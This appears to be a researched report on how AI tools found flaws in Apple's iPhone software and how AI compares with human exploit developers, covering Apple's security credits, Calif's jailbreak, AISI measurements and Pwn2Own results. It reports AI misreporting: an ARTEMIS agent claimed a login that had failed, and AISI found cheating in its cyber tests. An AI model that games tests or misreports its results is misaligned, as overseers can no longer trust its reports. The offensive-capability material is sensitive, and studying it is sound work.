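In November 2025 Apple fixed more than 50 problems in iOS 26.1 and its companion updates, including five WebKit flaws that Google's AI agent Big Sleep had found. Google DeepMind built the agent with Project Zero, the team that analysed FORCEDENTRY. Expert Insights' *Google AI Agent Identifies Vulnerabilities In Apple's Safari WebKit* (2025) describes one of the five as a buffer overflow and another as a use-after-free. Two more could corrupt memory, and the fifth could crash a process. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five months after these fixes, so AI could find bugs in the iPhone's browser before models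 became good at exploiting browser bugs.

On 29 June 2026, Apple released iOS 26.5.2, which fixed nearly 30 more WebKit flaws. AI tools found four of them, according to *Apple Fixes WebKit Flaws in iOS and macOS* (Paganini, 2026). Apple credits OpenAI's Codex Security with three, all of which could cause a crash. It credits the fourth, a use-after-free bug that could corrupt memory, to Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, working with Claude.

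The fourth flaw may be the one that Anthropic's Safari attack began with. Both were use-after-free bugs, and Apple fixed both in the same update. If they are the same bug, a flaw that Apple describes only as memory corruption was the first step in an attack that could read a user's email.

Apple would normally have held these fixes for the next full version, iOS 26.6. It told Reuters that it released them early because it needed to shorten the time between announcing a fix and getting it onto customers' phones. Paganini explains that AI can now turn a known flaw into a working exploit very quickly, as Anthropic's tests on Firefox patches had shown. Apple had no evidence that anyone had exploited these flaws, but an extra release takes work, so the early release is fairly good evidence that Apple considers the threat real.

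### Counting AI credits in Apple's notices

In its security notices, Apple credits the people who reported each flaw, and sometimes their AI tools. The table lists the nine WebKit flaws, and the kernel flaws with an AI credit, from Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (27 July 2026).

| Update | Component | AI tool | Flaws | Most serious effect stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
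| iOS 26.1 | WebKit | Google's Big Sleep | 5 | Memory corruption |
| iOS 26.5.2 | WebKit | OpenAI's Codex Security | 3 | Crash |
| iOS 26.5.2 | WebKit | Claude, with two Anthropic researchers | 1 | Memory corruption |
| iOS 26.6 | Kernel | XGPT, from the Chinese security firm ThreatBook | 1 | Kernel memory corruption |
| iOS 26.6 | Kernel | Xint Code | 1 | Crash |

Judging by these descriptions, none of the eleven flaws is worth much to a broker. Apple pays only $10,000 for an exploit that runs code inside Safari's page process and goes no further, and a bug that only crashes Safari gives an attacker less.

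Apple lists 19 kernel flaws in iOS 26.6, two of them AI finds. Eleven, including the one from Xint, could let an app crash the phone but apparently do no more. Five, including the one from XGPT, could corrupt or write to kernel memory. The other three could reveal kernel memory, expose user data or bypass network filters. Two AI finds are far too few to tell whether AI's share of the serious flaws is higher or lower than its share of the minor ones.

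A bug's stated effects can also be less serious than its actual ones. Apple described the SMB bug only as causing a crash, but Calif used it to take over an M5 Mac.

The count probably also misses some AI finds. Apple credits two Calif employees, Josh Maine and Huy Nguyen, with reporting four of the 19 kernel flaws and doesn't mention an AI tool. Calif used AI for much of its work on Apple software, so it may have used AI here too. Counting those four would raise AI's share from 2 in 19 to 6 in 19. But Apple did mention Claude when it credited Calif with the SMB bug, so Maine and Nguyen may have found these four without AI. Other researchers on the list may also have used AI without asking Apple to say so.

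An AI credit also doesn't show how much the tool did. An agent may have found the flaw overnight and written the report, or a researcher may have asked a model to explain a function.

The credits show more clearly how many people find the same flaws. Ten of the 19 kernel flaws have more than one finder, including one with 18 separate credits and another with 19. The flaw XGPT found has nine other finders. Linux's maintainers saw the same pattern and attributed it to people running similar AI tools. The same may be happening with the iPhone's kernel, although Apple's notices can't show how many of the finders used AI. A broker who had bought one of these widely reported flaws would have owned one of d'Antoine's half-days. Nobody else reported the Xint flaw, so it may have been harder to find, but its only stated effect is a crash.

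The total number of fixes has risen sharply. Apple's iOS and macOS 27.2 updates, released on 26 October, fixed 286 flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *iOS, macOS 27.2 Patch 286 Bugs*). A version such as iOS 18 received fixes for about 180 flaws over a whole year, according to Parker's *AI-Accelerated Exploit Development Is Collapsing the iOS Security Model*. The 286 includes macOS flaws, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but AI is a likely reason for much of the rise. The rise in total fixes is little evidence that the number of flaws that could contribute to an iPhone exploit chain has risen too.

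### Why the iPhone is harder for AI

Apple publishes the source code of WebKit, much of the kernel, dyld and several background services, so an AI model can search these much as it would search Firefox or Linux. For the rest of iOS, researchers have to decompile the software, reconstructing approximate source code from the compiled program. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki consider the closed parts accessible this way, and Anthropic's model found its Windows server flaw in a compiled file. But the reconstructed code lacks names and comments that help a reader understand what it is for.

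Testing is harder too. Researchers normally build AddressSanitizer, the crash oracle from the OpenBSD search, into a program when they compile it, so they can't use it in the same way on Apple's closed components. An iPhone also hides most of its workings from other software. Parker complains that this stops security products from detecting attacks, and it must also make it harder for an AI agent to see why its exploit failed. A jailbroken phone is much easier to inspect, but researchers need a working exploit to jailbreak it.

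The mitigations add work after a model has found a flaw. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki write that the mitigations together make it hard even to find something worth attacking. Someone testing a WebKit flaw in a bare copy of the engine on a Mac will not encounter most of them.

This may explain why the nine AI-credited flaws in the 2025 and June 2026 updates were all in WebKit. WebKit is open source, people can run it outside a phone, and its bugs often cause crashes that a tool can confirm. It is also an obvious target, so the pattern may be partly due to where people chose to look.

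### Calif's iPhone jailbreak

Calif turned to the iPhone after its specialists had attacked the M5 Mac with help from Mythos Preview. In October 2026, at the Hexacon security conference in Paris, the company demonstrated a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1, then the current version. A jailbreak removes the restrictions iOS places on what a phone's user and apps can do. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) reports that Calif revealed the jailbreak live on stage, and that a recording by the researcher Billy Ellis showed a command line with root access, the highest level of user rights on the system.

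The attack starts with a PDF sent to the phone by iMessage or Signal, according to MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert*. The user only has to open it, so this is a one-click attack. FORCEDENTRY also used a PDF but needed no action by the victim.

The jailbreak also survives a restart without help from a computer, which nobody had shown on current Apple hardware since iOS 9, released in 2015. *Hackeři ukázali jailbreak iPhonu 18 Pro, tohle tady dlouho nebylo* (Ondráček, 2026) describes full access to the system about two minutes after a restart, once the user has entered the passcode. A spy would value this highly, because an attack that doesn't survive a restart has to succeed again after each one.

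An attack like this would probably have been worth millions of dollars while it was secret, since Crowdfense offers at least $2.5 million for a one-click Safari attack that reaches the kernel. This attack uses a PDF in a message instead of Safari, but it also takes a single action. So this is the clearest public example of AI contributing to a high-value zero-day attack on an iPhone.

Calif has not explained the flaws or the steps of the attack. WinFuture writes that such an attack has to escape the sandbox, take over the kernel and overcome hardware defences such as pointer authentication. The iPhone 18 Pro is newer than the first iPhones with MIE, so Calif presumably had to deal with MIE as well.

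Later in October, Calif showed the jailbreak on Apple's folding phone, the iPhone Duo, the day the phone went on sale. The jailbreak worked almost unchanged on the Duo, which ran iOS 27.1, and this makes the result more convincing.

AI's contribution is much less clear. WinFuture reports that models, including some from Anthropic, helped with debugging and reverse engineering (working out how compiled software operates). Calif did not say which models it used. *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert* adds that AI helped find the flaws, alongside human know-how. Those tasks take up much of an exploit developer's time, so AI may have helped a lot. But the experts may have supplied the main ideas, chosen the route through the system and joined the parts together.

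Apple had not commented by the time WinFuture reported the demonstration. Calif told the German news site Heise that it would not publish the jailbreak, and that it had reported the flaws to Apple or would disclose them soon. iOS 27.2, released later in October, fixed most of them. If someone had bought the exploit chain at the start of the month, most of the flaws it relied on would soon have been fixed. The fixes aren't evidence that other researchers had found the same flaws, because Calif itself was reporting them.

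### Lockdown Mode

Apple offers Lockdown Mode to people who might be targets of highly sophisticated attacks. According to *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* (Adorno, 2026), it blocks most types of message attachment, some web technologies, and FaceTime calls from anyone the user hasn't called in the past 30 days. This removes many of the features an attacker could use to reach the phone, whether or not they have known flaws.

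Lockdown Mode had a good record before November 2026. Google recommended it to iPhone owners who could not update to a version safe from Coruna. MacRumors reported in March that the kit's developers had programmed Coruna to stop if a phone had Lockdown Mode on. Apple told TechCrunch that month that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode.

On 3 November, Calif posted a video of a jailbroken iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on. In the video, the user accepts a malicious PDF over AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files to nearby devices, and later updates the phone to iOS 27.2. The jailbreak appears to survive the update, according to MacRumors' *iPhone Jailbreak Gets Past Lockdown Mode and Survives an Update* (2026).

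The video is weaker evidence than the demonstration on stage. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026), from the anoni.net community, reports that by 8 November Calif had released no technical details and Apple had not responded. It also repeats a warning from the website MacTrast that such a video would be easy to fake, or that Calif could have jailbroken the phone before recording. Outright fakery seems unlikely, because Calif had just shown a similar attack in front of other researchers and Apple has fixed many flaws that Calif reported. But without the technical details, outsiders can't tell which of Lockdown Mode's protections were active when the attacker first gained control, or which ones the exploit got past.

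The change in delivery suggests that Lockdown Mode did make the attack harder. In October, Calif's PDF could arrive from anywhere by iMessage or Signal. In the November video it came over AirDrop, so the sender had to be nearby and the user had to accept the file. Calif has not said why it switched, but Lockdown Mode's block on message attachments is a plausible reason. Adorno notes that the demonstration was not a zero-click attack, the kind that Lockdown Mode is especially meant to prevent.

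It is also unclear whether Calif could jailbreak a phone that already had iOS 27.2. The update may have blocked the initial break-in without removing an attacker who was already in the phone, so people who updated before being attacked may have been safe from this attack.

### GPT-6 Cyber and 35 Apple flaws

Two weeks after the video, Forbes reported that Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber to find 35 flaws in Apple's software over the previous few months. *Investigadores descubren 35 vulnerabilidades en iPhone y Mac utilizando GPT-6 Cyber* (Vazquez, 2026) summarizes the report. The flaws affect the iPhone, Mac, iPad, Apple Watch, Apple TV and Vision Pro, which share a lot of code. Some could let an attacker take control of a phone or computer through a malicious website. Calif also wrote code that gets past certain Lockdown Mode protections.

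Calif says Apple has fixed many of the 35 flaws. OpenAI said that its model had found further Apple flaws and that Apple had acknowledged the work. Neither OpenAI nor Apple gave details of the fixes, so it's unclear how many of the 35 were serious or how many affected an iPhone. Apple fixed about eight times as many flaws in the 27.2 updates alone.

Calif's public demonstrations do not go as far as showing that GPT-6 Cyber can hack an iPhone through a web page, though the report is easy to read that way.

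| Claim | Device and version | How it starts | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root access that survives a restart | iPhone 18 Pro, iOS 27.0.1 | The user opens a PDF | Shown on stage and in videos |
| The same on a second model | iPhone Duo, iOS 27.1 | Not stated | Video |
| Jailbreak with Lockdown Mode on | iPhone 18 Pro, updated to iOS 27.2 during the video | The user accepts a PDF over AirDrop | Video only |
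| Control through a malicious website | Not stated | The user would open a page | Described as a possible effect of some flaws |

An attacker usually has to combine a browser flaw with several others to take control of an iPhone, as in DarkSword. Some of Calif's 35 flaws may work in such a combination, but nobody has publicly shown a browser attack built from them.

The connection between the 35 flaws and the jailbreak is also uncertain. WinFuture mentions Anthropic's models but not GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released two days after the Lockdown Mode video. Calif may have had GPT-6 Cyber before its release, since the company had been using the model for months by the time Forbes reported the work. The jailbreak may have used some of the 35 flaws, but it may also have used flaws that Calif found with other models or by hand.

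OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026). Thai Duong, Calif's chief executive, told Forbes that the model finds flaws and develops exploits much faster than earlier models. He expects security to get worse before it gets better, for iPhones and the internet in general. He thinks that in six months or a year, models may be able to write patches by themselves and remove many of the bugs. He still recommends Lockdown Mode because it protects against a wide range of other attacks.

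Duong and Oege de Moor, the head of XBOW, both say the model still needs specialists to set out the procedure and check that the flaws are real. Both men run companies that employ such specialists, which gives them a reason to say this. But they also benefit from impressive claims about what AI can do, so their agreement is some evidence that specialists are still needed.

XBOW tested GPT-6 Cyber on 65 open-source web applications with known flaws, and it found and exploited the flaws twice as fast as GPT-6.1 Sol. But it cost about 17 times as much for the same results, so GPT-6.1 Sol is the better choice for ordinary web bugs. For an iPhone exploit chain worth millions, the difference in model fees would matter much less than whether the model can find a missing link at all, which XBOW's test didn't measure.

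### How close AI has come to taking over an iPhone alone

None of the three strongest candidates is a clear example of an AI-built iPhone takeover. Anthropic's Safari attack only read data from the browser. Calif's jailbreak gave far more control, but a team of specialists built it with AI's help. DarkSword took over iPhones in real attacks, but the evidence that AI helped design it is weak.

None of them is a zero-click attack. Such an attack requires a flaw in code that handles a message, call or file without the user's help, and the attacker may have to exploit it without scripts, as NSO's engineers did in FORCEDENTRY. There is no public evidence that an AI system has solved a problem of this kind on an iPhone.

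This doesn't prove that AI can't do it. Companies that sell iPhone exploits have good reason to use the same models without telling anyone. Researchers like Calif's also choose what to show, and a PDF that makes app icons tumble across the screen is a better stage demonstration than an invisible attack. The evidence so far indicates that experts with AI can take over a current iPhone, and that AI without experts has done only parts of the job.

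Calif could settle much of this by publishing what its staff and the models each did in the jailbreak, as it largely did in April for an older Mac flaw. That record would show whether the model proposed the route from the PDF to root access or filled in the details of a specialist's existing plan.

### Whether bugs became cheap before exploits did

Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, whose company iVerify sells phone security, argued earlier in 2026 that AI had made iPhone bugs cheaper to find but not yet cheaper to exploit. The few people who can build a full exploit chain mostly work for Apple, security companies or governments, and models couldn't learn the methods these employers kept secret. Now that Coruna and DarkSword have leaked, the two expect models to learn from the leaked code and apply it to new targets.

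The first half of the argument has held up well on the iPhone. AI tools have been credited with finding flaws that mostly cause crashes or corrupt memory, while experts were closely involved in the one complete takeover. Calif described a similar division of work on the M5 Mac.

Results on other systems make it less certain that secrecy was the main obstacle. Mythos Preview exploited one Chrome flaw with a technique that nobody had publicly described, so AI doesn't always need a published or leaked method. Closed code and the difficulty of testing on a phone may therefore have protected the iPhone more than the shortage of published techniques did.

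The leak also doesn't explain Calif's early success very well. Mythos Preview helped Calif attack the M5 Mac, but its training data probably ended before the leaks, because Anthropic announced the model only weeks after the first reports of Coruna and DarkSword. Later models may well have learned from the leaked code. To measure its effect, researchers could give the same model a set of iPhone bugs twice, once with the leaked code and once without it, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

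Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki also predicted that more organisations would find iPhone zero-days, so each bug would stay secret for less time. The long lists of finders in the later iOS 26.6 fit this, although many people can find the same easy bug without finding the rare ones. The two also thought AI could cut experts' work on an exploit from a couple of months to weeks, days or hours. Calif's five-day Mac exploit, which also came later, fits this, but nobody knows how long the same team would have needed without AI.

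Another prediction was that attackers would wait for Apple to patch a flaw and then use AI to build an exploit for phones whose owners hadn't updated. In November the security firm Sekoia described a campaign that attacked iPhones through hacked and copied websites, using only flaws that Apple had already fixed. Sekoia attributed it, with moderate to high confidence, to a group widely linked to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. According to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android*, Apple had released the fixes between May 2024 and February 2026, and the attackers may have obtained the exploits from somebody else. Exploits for old flaws clearly still work, but attackers who use them months or years after the fix don't need AI to build them quickly.

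The boldest forecasts have little support so far. Parker, iVerify's chief product officer, wrote that a complete iPhone zero-day chain would no longer sell for more than $30 million and that some companies might hold hundreds of chains. Crowdfense's highest published offer in early 2026 was already only $7 million, and no public price list shows a collapse since then. There is also no public sign that ordinary criminals are using AI to build new iPhone chains. The criminals who used Coruna had obtained a finished kit.

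### The September zero-day

In September 2026, Apple patched CVE-2026-86950, the CoreGraphics flaw that Meta had reported and that attackers may already have used. AI tools had been searching Apple's software for at least a year by then, so the AI-assisted searches by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Calif had either missed the flaw or not reported it before attackers could use it.

AI might still have been able to find the flaw. CoreGraphics is closed source, and nobody has published a thorough AI search of it. The attackers may also have found the flaw long before current models existed, or used one of those models to find it. Researchers could test whether AI can find it by giving a recent model an unpatched copy of the library, without access to anything written about the flaw, and recording how many runs it needs.

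The small number of known attacks in 2026 is hard to interpret. It would fall if AI had eliminated the iPhone's usable flaws, but also if attackers had become better at hiding. iVerify argues that Apple has no scalable way to measure how rare these attacks are. iVerify sells a product to fill that gap, but its argument has some support, since investigators took years to notice Operation Triangulation.

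Finding a flaw is also only part of protecting people from it. On 26 October, four weeks after first releasing the CoreGraphics fix, Apple brought it to iOS 18 in an update for the iPhone XS, XS Max and XR. Until then, attackers targeting those older phones had a publicly known flaw to work with and, for part of that time, a public demonstration of how to trigger it.

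## Trials and contests that set AI against human experts

When a company announces what its AI has found, usually no human team has attempted the same job under the same conditions. A few trials and contests come closer to a direct comparison, but none pitted an AI system working alone against people known to build iPhone exploit chains. Interpreting each result therefore requires knowing which part of an expert's work was tested and who the humans were.

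### Ten professionals and an AI agent on a university network

The most direct comparison took place on a large research university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten security professionals and several AI agents searched the network for weaknesses. All of them started with a student's access rights. The professionals received $2,000 each and worked for about ten hours.

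The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervisor model gives tasks to sub-agents and a separate module checks each finding before submission. They ran two versions, one using only GPT-5 and the other a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for informative to 8 for critical, and for complexity, based on how hard the flaw was to detect and to exploit. Anyone who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost points equal to a fifth of the exploit's difficulty.

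| Participant | Valid findings | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring human | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second human | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Third human | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring human | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

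The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, and its valid findings were more severe on average than the winner's, at 6 severity points each compared with 3.4. But 18% of its submissions were wrong, while most of the professionals made no false reports. In one case, an ARTEMIS agent reported that it had logged in with a default password when the server had sent it back to the login page.

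The trial is often cited for its costs. The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour to run, about the same as an average American penetration tester, whom organisations pay about $60 an hour to break into their systems and report how. A version that cost $18 an hour came seventh.

Lin and colleagues also looked at why ARTEMIS had missed flaws that people found. They chose four of these flaws and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying strength. With the strongest hints, it found three of the four. When told only which machine to examine, it found one. They conclude that the agent had more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting one. The agent had only one attempt per flaw at each level of hint, so luck may explain part of the difference.

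One of the flaws ARTEMIS missed, which eight of the ten professionals found, required using a graphical interface. ARTEMIS worked through text commands and struggled with the interface. Working this way helped it on an older server, where the professionals gave up because their web browsers would not load the outdated page, but ARTEMIS got in without a browser.

The trial mainly tested the first three stages of an expert's work, up to confirming that a flaw is real. The exploits were simple by the standards of a phone attack. Participants got in through weak passwords, outdated software and badly written database queries, and nobody had to escape a browser's sandbox or bypass pointer authentication. Penetration testing is a different job from building phone exploits. The result is also weak evidence about current models, since ARTEMIS used models from 2025.

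The ranking is not robust. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for proper statistical tests. The winner had researched the network extensively before timing began, and the university's IT staff knew about the trial and let through activity they would normally have blocked.

### Measuring AI against experts' working time

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models with people indirectly. It records or estimates how long an expert would need for each of a set of self-contained hacking tasks, then calculates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026.

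In February, AISI estimated that this time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take almost five doublings, or nearly two years. The newest models reached eight hours much sooner. The test set has six tasks that AISI thinks would take an expert eight to twelve hours. By May, Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and did the same with the sixth once AISI removed the limit on how much text a model could process.

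These results are impressive but a little less precise than they look. AISI timed real experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks. Its normal limit of 2.5 million tokens per task also lowers the models' success rate. Without it, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

AISI also runs two larger simulations in which a model must carry out a long attack on a small company's network. Mythos Preview completed the first, a 32-step attack, in six of ten attempts. It completed the second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. However, the model starts with a foothold inside the network, which nobody defends, so the simulations leave out much of what makes a real target hard to attack.

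The main problem with using AISI's tasks to judge AI on phone exploits is that they are too short. XBOW estimates that a four-person team would need at least six months to build a Chrome chain without AI. That is roughly 4,000 hours of work, more than 300 times as long as AISI's longest task. A model that reliably does a day's work might manage a six-month project by dividing it into pieces, or it might get stuck where a specialist would know what to try next. AISI's tasks can't show which would happen.

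AISI found in July that GLM-5.2, the strongest model it tested that anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If it doesn't widen again, within a year many more people will be able to attempt whatever the leading models can now do to a well-defended target.

### The AI Cyber Challenge and the HackerOne leaderboard

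Two well-known contests from 2025 are less useful as comparisons with experts than their fame suggests.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge that year. According to *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?*, a security researcher's account of looking for bugs with Claude, 42 teams competed to build fully autonomous systems that find and repair flaws. No human experts searched the same code for comparison, and the contest didn't test whether the systems could turn a flaw into an attack.

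The final scored both planted flaws and real ones. Because the organisers know how many flaws they planted, they can calculate what share each system missed, which nobody can do for OpenBSD or iOS. But somebody who deliberately adds a mistake to a program is unlikely to produce one as subtle as the OpenBSD flaw. The real flaws that a system finds are better evidence, although nobody knows how many others it missed.

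The other contest, HackerOne's leaderboard, is permanent. Companies use HackerOne to pay outsiders for reports of flaws, and the leaderboard ranks those outsiders. XBOW's AI system climbed it in 2025. The ranking was good evidence that AI could find ordinary flaws in websites at scale, because here the system did compete with people, on real software, and the companies had a financial reason to reject bad reports.

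HackerOne's leaderboard adds up points from many reports, which suits a system that can examine hundreds of websites at once, around the clock. A specialist who spends six months on one iPhone exploit chain and sells it privately would not appear on it. XBOW's later Chrome exploit chain is better evidence about high-value zero-days than its HackerOne rank.

Anthropic has entered Claude in hacking competitions designed for people, where everyone attempts the same prepared puzzles. According to Anthropic, Claude often finished in the top quarter during 2025 but fell behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges. These results predate Mythos Preview, and models have improved a lot since then.

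### Pwn2Own Berlin, May 2026

Pwn2Own is the public contest closest to the work brokers pay for. Contestants must use zero-days to take over fully updated products in front of judges. They choose a product from a list and do the other four stages themselves. Many are professional exploit developers, and no other public event attracts as many people with that skill. But nobody enters an AI system by itself, so the results show what experts achieve while AI is available, not whether AI could replace them.

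The contest in Berlin awarded $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). The Taiwanese team DEVCORE won $505,000 of that. Its best-known member, Orange Tsai, earned $175,000 for chaining four logic flaws to escape the sandbox of Microsoft's Edge browser. The search method Anthropic used in April had handled this kind of expert work poorly.

Human experts also fail. The Zero Day Initiative (2026), the Trend Micro programme that runs the contest, recorded that two researchers from Palo Alto Networks could not get a Safari exploit to work. They were attempting only to take over the page process, the easiest part of a Safari exploit chain. Comparisons that count an AI's failures should account for the human success rate on hard targets, which is well below 100%.

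AI changed Pwn2Own before the contest began. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) reported that submissions to the Zero Day Initiative's bounty programme were up 450% on the previous year. Close to 100 contest entries arrived in the last three days of registration, and for the first time the organisers turned away people who had working exploits. Dustin Childs, who speaks for the programme, attributed the increase directly to researchers using AI to find bugs and write the required documents. He added that "advanced researchers are still finding bugs missed by AI code reviews."

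One of the people turned away, known as ggwhyp, had a full attack on Firefox for Windows and reported it to Mozilla instead. According to Childs, Mozilla's fix then broke other contestants' Firefox entries, but OpenAI attributed the withdrawals to the fix for a flaw that GPT-5.5 had found. Perhaps ggwhyp and OpenAI found the same flaw, or perhaps Mozilla fixed two flaws at about the same time and each fix broke some entries. Either way, the withdrawals are weaker evidence than they first appeared that an AI model had anticipated the experts' attacks.

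TrendAI's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) has the best information about how contestants used AI. It draws on answers from some of the teams that attacked AI products, all of which had used a language model. Nearly all had used one to write the paper that must accompany an exploit. Many had used a coding agent to look for bugs, and all of those teams reported a lot of false positives. Some teams had used AI mainly to develop the exploit, especially to disguise it from security software. None reported using Mythos Preview.

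These answers don't cover the teams that attacked browsers and operating systems, where the largest prizes were. But they fit the pattern at Calif and XBOW, where AI did much of the searching and people decided which findings were real. They also suggest that many teams were finding the same flaws. Four teams attacked Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, and in two cases the judges ruled that an earlier contestant had already used the same flaw.

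### Pwn2Own Ireland, October 2026

The autumn contest focused on phones and household devices and drew a record number of phone entries. Its prizes are an example of scoring by value, and Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) lists the amounts and points at stake.

| Target | Prize | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10, remotely | $300,000 | 30 |
| Google Pixel 10, over USB | $75,000 | 7.5 |
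| Samsung Galaxy S26, remotely | $50,000 | 5 |
| Oracle's AI database | $40,000 | 4 |
| Office printer | $20,000 | 2 |

A contestant would therefore have to compromise 15 printers to match one remote attack on a Pixel. Pixel Magazine's *Galaxy S26 volta a cair no Pwn2Own com três novos ataques* (2026) reports that the Japanese team Ikotas Labs used seven zero-days to break into Oracle's database, a target worth $40,000. This would have looked like a major achievement if the organisers had counted zero-days. At the end of the contest, the team chained several flaws to take over a Pixel 10 and received $300,000, according to Gibson's *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (2026). That attack reversed the final standings and won Ikotas the title.

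*Pixel 10 Hacked 3 Times at Pwn2Own Ireland Despite Patches* (Jungco, 2026) reports that three teams remotely took over a fully patched Pixel 10. One was Xint, which sells AI bug-finding. It earned $150,000 for an attack that included one flaw somebody else had already reported, and it came second overall. Xint's entries listed people by name, and the company does not appear to have said publicly how much its AI tool contributed. This was probably the contest result most relevant to AI and phones, but it would be far more informative with a record of how Xint divided the work between people and the tool.

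Ikotas Labs has also made no known public statement on this point. One of its members, Satoki Tsuji, wrote in May that AI was causing the mass discovery of zero-days, but he was describing the large number of entries in Berlin, not his own methods.

Contestants used 98 zero-days and won $1,262,000 in total. The previous year's contest in Ireland paid $1,024,750 for 73 (Paganini, 2025, *Summoning Team won Master of Pwn as Pwn2Own Ireland Rewards $1,024,750*). The number of flaws rose by 34% but the prize money by only 23%, so the average prize per flaw fell from about $14,000 to $12,900. We would expect such a fall if AI were helping more with finding ordinary flaws than valuable ones, but it is weak evidence because the list of targets and the prizes also changed.

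### What distorts the comparisons

Time and money are hard to equalise between AI and human experts. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, so its ten hours contained more work than a person's. If Lin and colleagues had equalised money instead, the $2,000 they paid each professional would have bought about 34 hours of the better version of ARTEMIS or 110 hours of the cheaper one. At Pwn2Own, the audience sees an exploit run for a few minutes but not the weeks or months of preparation, so it can't work out what the attack cost.

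Limits on computing power can also change the answer. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task, a small fraction of the 100 million it allows in its network simulations, and it found that performance would probably still improve beyond that. AISI has also found cheating in all its tests of cyber ability, so a high score may partly reflect tricks that would be useless against a real target. Testing on live networks and new software at least makes it unlikely that a model is simply remembering a known flaw.

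Trials also have to define success. In *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?*, Claude tested an attack on a small program and correctly reported that it worked. But the attack required control over the program's settings, and anyone with that control could already run whatever they liked. When told to try harder, Claude produced a second attack that worked but again broke no real security rule. An automatic test would have passed both. Someone outside the company whose product is on trial has to judge whether an attack gives the attacker anything new.

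The most serious gap in this evidence is that the strongest human teams and AI models are missing. A team with a secret iPhone exploit chain has little reason to enter a contest when a broker would pay far more for it, and government teams usually can't take part. Public results therefore probably understate how well human experts do the most valuable work. On the AI side, nobody questioned in Berlin had used Mythos Preview, and the model behind Anthropic's five exploit chains is still unreleased. It is hard to say which absence matters more.

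### Designing a fair test

A better trial is possible with methods that already exist, although it would be expensive.

1. **Targets.** A manufacturer supplies about ten closed-source components from a version of its software that it has not yet released. Nobody can have published anything about flaws in the new code, and neither side can prepare for months.
2. **Groups.** One group consists of specialists working without AI, one of specialists with AI, and one of AI systems that receive a single opening instruction. The organisers record everything that people type.
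3. **Budgets.** Every group has the same amount of money, which has to cover salaries, model fees and failed attempts.
4. **Judging.** Outside experts run each exploit on clean devices without knowing which group wrote it. Someone else first rewrites the reports in a uniform style. Writing style would be a poor clue in any case, since contestants in Berlin already let language models write their papers.
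5. **Scoring.** The organisers fix a price for each level of control before the trial starts, so that a type of flaw doesn't lose its value merely because an AI finds it.

The trial should use at least two budgets, because which side does better may depend on how much there is to spend. XBOW spent about $40,000 on model fees for its Chrome chain. The same sum would pay a penetration tester at $60 an hour for about 670 hours, and an exploit specialist for fewer, but XBOW estimates that a human team would need around 4,000. A small budget would therefore almost guarantee that the humans lose. With a million dollars, the specialists would have time to finish, and the AI group might run out of useful things to try.

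For the score, each flaw or chain could earn its fixed price *V*, multiplied by the share of attempts *r* in which the exploit works. It would earn nothing if the manufacturer already knew about it:

score = sum of *V* × *r* over all previously unknown flaws and chains

Suppose one group finds 40 minor flaws, each worth $1,000 on Apple's scale, and demonstrates all of them reliably, for a score of 40,000. Another group finds a single way out of Safari's sandbox, worth $300,000, that works 60% of the time, for a score of 180,000. The second group wins by more than 4 to 1 when findings are scored by value, although a simple count would put the first ahead by 40 to 1. A bypass that is useless alone but completes a chain should also be given a dollar value, or the test would leave out some of the scarcest work.

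Ten targets is close to the minimum for comparing two groups, and a single contest on one phone can't settle much, whatever the result. If the groups were equally good and each target had one winner, one particular group would still win at least eight of the ten targets in about one contest in 18, and at least nine in about one in 93.

Finding suitable human experts would still be the hardest part, and Apple may be best placed to find them. Its own attack team, which tested Memory Integrity Enforcement, has the relevant skill and doesn't sell exploits, so its members would lose nothing by taking part. They know Apple's software from the inside, so the AI group would need the same documents and source code for a fair comparison. Apple would also have to agree to publish the result even if its team lost.
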